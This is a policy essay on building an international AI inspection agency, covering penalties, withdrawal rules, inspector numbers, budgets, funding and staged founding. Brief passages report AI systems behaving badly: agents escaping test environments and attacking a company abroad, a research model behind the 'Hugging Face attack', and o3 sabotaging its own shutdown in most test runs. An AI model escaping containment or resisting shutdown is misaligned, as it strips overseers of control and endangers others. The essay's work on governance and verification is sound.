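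| Suspension of rights | The governing council, or automatically for missed declarations | Within 14 days of the final report | Half of the council members who vote |
| Loss of chip supply | The few states that export AI chips and chipmaking machines | Days, if their licensing laws are ready | Each exporter, for its own sales |
| Loss of market access | Every certified member, under its own law | Three to six months | In practice, any very large importer |
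| Referral to the UN Security Council | The governing council refers; the Security Council acts | Days to refer; ten months or more for sanctions | Any of the five permanent members |

The OPCW gave Syria 90 days to correct its declaration, but a developer could complete most of a training run in that time. A shorter period is fair if the member only has to find some missing chips or explain a job log. The Director-General should be able to grant this period without a vote, because most discrepancies will be honest mistakes and a council debate would amount to accusing the member.

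Suspending a member's rights is easy, but it hurts only members who value those rights. North Korea's exit from the IAEA also shows that a small penalty may drive a member out before anyone has tried a larger one. Still, the agency could make some suspensions automatic. When the IAEA's board voted on Iran in September 2026, one of its 35 members couldn't take part because it hadn't paid its dues, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. A member that missed two quarterly chip declarations could lose its vote in the same way, without any government having to accuse it.

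When a vote is necessary, the required majority should be a share of the votes cast. The resolution on Iran got 23 votes, one short of two thirds of all 35 seats. Only 45% of the OPCW's 193 members voted to suspend Syria. Both measures had far more supporters than opponents, but they would have failed under a rule requiring two thirds of the whole membership. As with challenge inspections, the accused state shouldn't vote.

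Chip exporters could act fastest, and there are few of them, but an export ban would leave the offender's existing chips working. A country that already had 116,000 of the newer chips could finish the training run that provoked the ban, and would be hurt only when it needed more or better chips. The ban would also have to cover chips rented from foreign cloud providers. Each exporter should be able to impose the ban without the others' consent. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this to block updates to the Arrangement's export control lists.

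Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's two referrals of Iran show how much this matters. In 2006 Russia and China supported the referral, and the Council imposed sanctions in less than 11 months. In 2026 they joined Iran in stating that the second referral lacked a legal basis.

The 2015 Iran deal included a way round the Security Council veto. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" to restore the sanctions in 2025. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran, Russia and China deny the snapback was valid, so the procedure couldn't make them cooperate. But the same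 principle would suit the agency's trade penalties, which the Security Council doesn't control. They could begin 30 days after the agency's governing council declared non-compliance, unless two thirds of the members voting chose to stop them.

### Making a certificate worth keeping

Countries usually enforce sanctions incompletely because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so that many states would have to cooperate to avoid enforcing a penalty.

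The incentive depends on how much trade a state would put at risk. Let M be the value of its AI-related trade with certified members, T the value of its trade with the offender, and p the chance that it loses its certificate if it ignores the ban. It has a financial reason to enforce the ban if

p × M > T.

If M is 100 and T is 20, a 25% chance of losing the certificate is enough to deter a violation. If the offender were the United States, M might be 50 and T 60, and even certain loss of the certificate wouldn't be enough.

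The scheme's import ban would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with help from an uncertified model. Members could start with goods and services that are easier to identify, such as chips, cloud computing and paid access to models. World trade rules allow exceptions for security and protecting life and health, though a country that lost business could dispute whether those exceptions applied.

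### Refusal of entry and withdrawal

A host can nearly always find a reason to refuse inspectors. North Korea said its two sites were military. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says the bombing has made safe access "materially impossible", while the United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle remains. The danger at a bombed site may well be real, but according to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said in November that he and Iran had already signed an agreement in Cairo on safety and contamination, and that Iran now wants a wider political settlement before inspectors return.

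The treaty should set a deadline so that a refusal of access can't turn into a negotiation. For example, a host that cited danger or secrecy would have five days to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. If it didn't, the governing council would vote within a week on whether the agency could still verify the host's declaration. Exporters would stop deliveries to the site in the meantime.

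Withdrawal is a bigger loophole. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it was due to take effect, WISE International reported. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving almost immediately, treating the earlier notice as if it had only a day left to run. The treaty's members have never issued an agreed statement on whether it left, and the IAEA says it has no authority to decide. Some Iranians now want their country to leave too. Grossi said leaving would be a sovereign decision but an unwise one.

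Three months' notice of withdrawal would be far too short for AI. A country could start a 100-day training run on the day it gave notice and be outside the treaty about ten days before the run finished. A year's notice would be better, with inspections continuing throughout. If a country suspended its notice and later revived it, the full year should start again. The conference should have to decide within 30 days whether a withdrawal was valid, and a country should remain responsible for any breach it committed before leaving.

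Most nuclear safeguards agreements lapse when a state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporters of AI chips could avoid the same problem by writing inspection rights into their sales contracts, so that the rights last as long as the chips do. A government willing to break a treaty might ignore the contract too, but it would lose repairs and software updates as well as new chips.

### Breaches by a permanent member

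Russia or the Soviet Union was accused of violations in three of Wasil and colleagues' five case studies. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022. The US State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was not complying, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. In June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. There was no higher authority that either country would obey if the dispute were taken to it. Both said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

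An AI agency would have the same trouble with the United States or China. Either could veto Security Council sanctions. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory stop supplying American companies, but all three depend on the United States for their security. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so suppliers can't threaten to cut off the chips they already withhold. Access to chips might work better as a reward for joining the treaty and complying with it.

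The main penalty for either country would be the other's response. If inspectors found that China had exceeded the training limit, the United States could exceed it too. That would make everyone less safe, so the treaty should provide for smaller steps. A country that refused one inspection could lose the right to request one, and a training run above the limit could entitle the other side to a single run of the same size. The two governments would also need a way to talk privately before taking any of these steps. Under START I, a commission of American and Russian officials met confidentially several times a year, and Wasil and colleagues say it helped resolve disputes.

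### Is an agency without force useless?

People who think so can point to all three countries. North Korea built a bomb after inspectors had caught it breaking the rules and the Security Council had twice told it to comply. Iran has kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium for almost 18 months, despite a series of resolutions. Syria's hidden weapons came to light because rebels overthrew its government, after votes in The Hague had failed to expose them.

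Early detection by an organisation people trust has value by itself, because it gives others time to act and a reason to act together. The North Korean case supports this more than its reputation suggests. Inspectors found the plutonium discrepancy within months, and the crisis that followed led to a freeze that kept the reactor shut for eight years. In the first Iranian case, Russia and China would probably have been less willing to back sanctions on the word of the United States alone, whose claims about Iraq's weapons had recently proved false.

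But detection was often neither early nor trusted. Iran's secret nuclear work had gone on for almost two decades when inspectors learned of it from an opposition group. Governments also have another reason to keep inspectors out if they expect a finding to lead to bombing. Iran alleges that the board's finding caused the June 2025 attacks, although their timing doesn't show that it did.

The critics are right about a country that no powerful state is willing to confront, since a finding won't stop its training run. The reply to them is stronger for an agreement between the United States and China. Either country could answer a breach by resuming its own training, without approval from the governing council or the Security Council, so each mainly needs to learn of a breach in time. A warning after two months would leave it only slightly behind, but one that took three years, as the findings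 on Iran and Syria did, would come many generations of models too late.

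## Staff, budget and the order in which to build the agency

To warn its members within two months, the agency needs enough inspectors and enough money to pay them. The IAEA gives some idea of the scale. It has about 2,560 employees from over 125 countries, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets its regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The safeguards department had around 870 staff in October 2022, including about 275 inspectors who regularly went into the field (IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards*).

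The OPCW is much smaller, with roughly 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million a year. The closest comparison in AI is Britain's AI Security Institute, which spends about £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It tests models but doesn't inspect data centres.

### How many inspectors

Suppose the agency visits 60 large sites four times a year and sends five inspectors for five days each time. Those visits take 60 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 6,000 person-days a year. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the agency needs 60 inspectors. All of these numbers are illustrative.

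One hundred field days per inspector looks optimistic. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023. That is about 51 days for each of the 275 inspectors counted a year earlier. Travel, training and report writing presumably take up much of the rest of their time. The table shows how much the answer depends on this and the other assumptions.

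| Assumptions | Person-days | Inspectors at 100 field days | Inspectors at 51 field days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sites, four visits, five people for five days | 6,000 | 60 | 118 |
| The same visits to 120 sites | 12,000 | 120 | 235 |
| 60 sites, four visits, 20 people for four days | 19,200 | 192 | 376 |
| The 20-person team four times a year at the ten largest sites; five people for five days, twice a year, at the other 50 | 5,700 | 57 | 112 |

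The 20-person team comes from the hypothetical inspection described earlier. Sending it everywhere would more than triple the work, so the plan in the last row seems the most sensible. The IAEA also concentrates its visits on the most sensitive material.

Sixty sites would cover only the largest data centres. If the world's 20.2 million frontier chips were in sites of 10,000 each, there would be about 2,000 sites to declare. Sending five people for five days to 5% of those sites each year, chosen by lottery, would take another 2,500 person-days, or 49 inspectors. Five resident inspectors at each of six companies would add 30 more. That brings the total to about 190, three times the first estimate.

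### The cost of all four parts

The IAEA's safeguards department has about 3.2 staff for every inspector, including the analysts who study declarations and satellite images. At that ratio, an agency with 190 inspectors would need about 600 people in its inspectorate and compute office together. The safeguards department's share of the IAEA's regular budget is almost €200,000 per employee. The table uses that cost for everyone except staff in the standards division, where it uses an assumed €350,000 each because AI testers are expensive.

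| Part | Staff | Yearly cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards division | 200 | €110 million | Includes €40 million for computing |
| Compute office | 220 | €44 million | Analysts and registrars |
| Technical inspectorate | 380 | €76 million | One technician, planner or trainer per inspector |
| Public accountability arm | 80 | €16 million | Includes the evaluation office |
| Shared services | 250 | €50 million | 22% of staff, matching administration's share of the IAEA's operating budget |
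| Total | 1,130 | €296 million | |

The total is about two thirds of the IAEA's regular budget, though it could easily be wrong by half. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, it would pay for about six weeks' use of the 116,000 chips in one large training run.

Equipment would cost extra. The IAEA's safeguards department has about 55,600 pieces of equipment in active use, which cost over €259 million, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The department expects to need more money for replacements from the late 2020s than it has received in the past. Scanners and secure test machines for AI would go out of date sooner than radiation detectors, so the founders should budget for replacements from the first year.

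Training may hold the agency back more than money does. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course, and the two most recent groups had 11 people each. At that rate, training 190 inspectors would take about nine years, even if each group started as soon as the previous one finished. The AI agency would need much larger classes and somewhere to practise. Member states lend the IAEA nuclear facilities for this, and the AI agency would have to ask its members to lend it data centres.

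### Hiring people who could work for the laboratories

Britain's institute has offered senior technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, which is a lot for a civil servant, but the leading laboratories can pay several times as much once shares are included. If the agency paid normal UN salaries, many testers would treat the job as a way to get hired by the companies they tested. It should therefore have its own pay scale for perhaps 200 specialists, although governments may object. The IAEA has recently been cutting staff benefits, and the EU (2026) supports the effort to control costs but hopes the savings won't make it harder to recruit and keep good staff.

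Staff borrowed from national institutes would help the agency open quickly, and their own governments would pay them. But a tester who expects to return to a ministry in London or Beijing has a reason not to embarrass it, so borrowed staff could build tests and train inspectors but shouldn't sign findings. Even a few donated posts can affect who gets hired. The IAEA is asking donors to pay for up to 20 junior technical positions, and governments that can't afford to sponsor anyone will have less say in who fills them.

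If inspectors needed national security clearances, a government could block an inspector by refusing to grant one. The agency should do its own background checks, even though a small organisation will miss some spies that an intelligence service would catch. American export law could also block staff. The licence rule that the US government imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 covered all foreign users, so a similar rule would keep out most of the agency's evaluators. The law that implements the treaty would have to exempt them.

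Inspectors' nationality is also sensitive. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve its inspectors, according to the vacancy notice *Multiple positions*, and a state can still refuse individuals. Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors in 2023. A ceiling on the share of inspectors from any one country, for example 15%, would be better than strict national quotas, which would make hiring harder because people who can test frontier models come from a few countries. The new agency should also train people from other countries. The IAEA's nine-month traineeship has taken 191 people from 75 countries since 1983.

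The last problem is where inspectors go when they leave. The IAEA advertised an inspector's post in 2025 with a 36-month contract (*Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*), and the OPCW limits most staff to seven years. Short terms keep inspectors from getting too close to the companies, but they also keep inspectors thinking about their next job. If the agency bans its testers for a year from joining a company they tested, it should pay them for that year. With 200 testers on three-year contracts, about 67 would leave annually. Paying each of them €150,000 would cost about €10 million a year, which seems reasonable if it means testers don't need to please a future employer.

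### Who pays, and what they get for it

Assessed contributions, the dues that members owe by formula, pay for most of the IAEA's regular work, but members don't always pay on time. In June 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, hadn't paid that year's dues. Members also owed €124.2 million from 2025, nearly a third of that year's total, according to another EU statement. The UN has the same problem. It was owed $1.586 billion in December 2025, and its 2026 budget cuts 2,900 posts, as IISD reports.

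Members can also cut a budget by freezing it. The IAEA asked for its budget to rise with prices in 2026 and 2027, but its members agreed to no increase. The G77 (2026), a group of developing countries, counts the freeze in the second year as a further reduction of 3.8%.

| Source of money | Who pays | Main weakness | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Member states, mostly according to national income | Members pay late | The largest contributors |
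| Company fees | Developers and data centres that the agency inspects | A few companies provide nearly all the money | Those companies |
| Levy on chips | Chipmakers, who pass the cost on to buyers | Income falls when chip sales do | States that make chips and collect the levy |

If member states paid dues on a scale like the UN's, the United States and China would together owe about 42% of the total, so either could cause a crisis by paying late. Charging companies fees instead would avoid this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets nearly all of its budget from the industry it regulates, and it sets the fees by rule, so a power company can't bargain over them after a bad inspection. The AI agency should also set its fees by rule and put them all into a common fund. Even so, if one laboratory paid a fifth of the budget, a threat by that laboratory to move abroad would worry the Director-General.

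A levy on AI chips would spread the cost more widely. If chipmakers sold ten million a year at about $31,000 each, a levy of $35 a chip, just over 0.1% of the price, would pay for the whole agency. The international oil pollution funds set a precedent by collecting money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. But the agency's income would then rise with chip sales and fall if its members agreed to limit them.

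The best arrangement is probably to fund salaries from dues, routine inspections from fixed fees and a reserve from a small levy. The IAEA's secretariat wants to raise its reserve to one twelfth of the regular budget, or about a month's spending. A reserve of six months' spending would be safer for an agency with two members large enough to cause a crisis.

### What to build first

IPS Journal argues that governments can create institutions quickly if they start with what a new body needs to do. The International Energy Agency (IEA) is its best example. Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, and 16 oil-importing countries signed the IEA's founding agreement in November 1974. They began applying it before all their parliaments had ratified it. The agency worked without France, which stayed out until 1992.

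The G7 launched the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty, and FATF published its 40 recommendations against money laundering the next year. In 2000 it started naming places that didn't cooperate. Banks became more cautious about dealing with them, and by 2006 all 23 had done enough to come off the list. FATF reviews countries' laws and how well they are applied, but it doesn't send inspectors to search a bank that refuses to open its records.

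These precedents suggest building the agency in three stages. The staff numbers below are rough guesses.

| Stage | What can open | Who has to agree | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared tests, containment standards, an incident registry and an emergency contact list | Any group of willing governments | 180 |
| 2 | The chip register, reports from cloud providers, and practice inspections in members' data centres | States that make chips and chipmaking machines | 450 |
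| 3 | Inspections of most frontier data centres, and limits on training runs | The United States and China | 1,130 |

The first stage would cost about €70 million a year, a little less than Britain spends on its institute. Singapore wants its proposed convention to start with much the same work, namely comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. Each government would first have to decide whom to send. IPS Journal points out that the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, works because its members are officials with roughly the same duties, whereas few countries have an AI ministry.

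In the second stage, the register would depend heavily on records from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which would probably refuse to share them if the United States objected. The United States would therefore have to tolerate the register, though it might not have to join at this stage.

An international agency can do a lot before the last powerful states ratify its treaty. The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but it can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. The AI agency could similarly run its register and practise inspections for years before it had a right to enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

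### Tying market access to safety tests

The states most likely to found the agency are middle powers, which build few frontier models but buy a lot of AI. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU combine their markets and let companies sell there only if they accept independent audits and testing before release. The governments would also share test facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. At a meeting in Ottawa, AI policy experts made a similar case for a coalition, possibly led by Canada, and some privately doubted that the United States was a "good-faith actor" on AI safety (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

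In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht thinks safety advocates in middle powers should give up the "unrealistic pursuit of leverage and global governance". He would rather they worked on making the use of AI go well at home, which he thinks is important and achievable work that few people are doing.

Leicht is probably too pessimistic about testing. A developer would rather spend a few weeks on tests than lose customers in Europe, India and Japan, and he acknowledges that it can't feasibly build a wholly separate product for one market. He is more persuasive about rules that might make a company lose its lead, such as a limit on training. A company might then leave those markets for a while, and Washington might retaliate on its behalf. Market access also gives the coalition no leverage over models that a company never sells. The research model behind most of the Hugging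 Face attack was never sold, so the coalition's rules would have to cover a company's internal testing as well as its products.

Chip supply might give middle powers more leverage. Forethought, a research group, describes a deal in which they keep supplying the United States with chips in return for continued access to frontier AI. It suggests that allies could eventually secure the deal by demanding kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. Forethought sees this as a much later step, for when the world understands what AGI means for national power. Inspection rights would be a much more modest request in exchange for chips.

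### Would great powers accept limits?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1963 test ban treaty fits this pattern because both sides could keep testing underground. The finding is the best historical argument against the agency's third stage, and supporters of that stage don't have a good counterexample.

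They can reply that the earlier stages don't ask anyone to give up AI, and that limits on training would apply only once both the United States and China had joined. A state can also want limits for its own protection. Unlike missiles, AI agents have already broken out of their test environments on their own and done something like attacking a company in another country. It is uncertain whether this changes governments' calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which form of governance is most feasible. Their options include an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty.

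In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that a treaty would harm whichever side obeyed it. They expect that American courts would enforce the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They regard its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as an attempt to write the rules. They think inspection wouldn't help because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, software and talent.

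They are right that a treaty nobody could check would favour cheats, but their own policy needs much of the same checking. They want controls on cloud access and on chips already in use, which nobody can enforce without knowing where the chips are and who is renting them. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on the chip supply chain will last only five to ten years, which is a reason to bargain while it lasts.

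Their policy also does little about models that escape their developers' control. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers told it to allow shutdown. They take this as a sign that controlling the spread of such models is very important. But denying chips to China wouldn't stop an American model from behaving this way, and moving faster would leave less time to find out why it does.

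Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible. He argued that the most advanced work may be secret, and that the technology spreads fast and has an enormous number of users. He's right about models that people can already download, and the agency shouldn't claim otherwise. But the agency would be looking for the next large training run, which for now needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of power. If developers eventually need far fewer chips, his objection will apply to new models too.

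American politics may settle the matter first. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but not the 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House needed to override a presidential veto. A treaty would also need two thirds of the Senate, and only the president can submit one. Donald Trump rejects global control of AI, so the United States seems unlikely to join before his term ends in January 2029.

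Wiblin guesses that only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. He wants people to draft good legislation now, so that it's ready when politicians suddenly want it. Treaty drafters could do the same. Congress could also put more money for the federal AI testing centre into a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, which would give the first stage a stronger American partner.

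### The next decisions

| Date | Meeting | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Informal plenary of the UN General Assembly on responsible AI | Nothing binding, but governments could show whether they want treaty negotiations |
| May 2027 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A common format for incident reports, and national contacts |
| June 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | A joint safety agenda for the middle powers, and money for the first stage |

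Support for Singapore's convention is the most useful thing to watch before the December meeting. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations, according to Biometric Update. They signed as individuals, so their governments may not agree.

LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive in Geneva with clear red lines for frontier AI. Governments could also bring money. If the 20 states on the Call's September list split the cost of the first stage equally, each would pay about €3.5 million a year. The agency could then start hiring testers without waiting for the United States or China.
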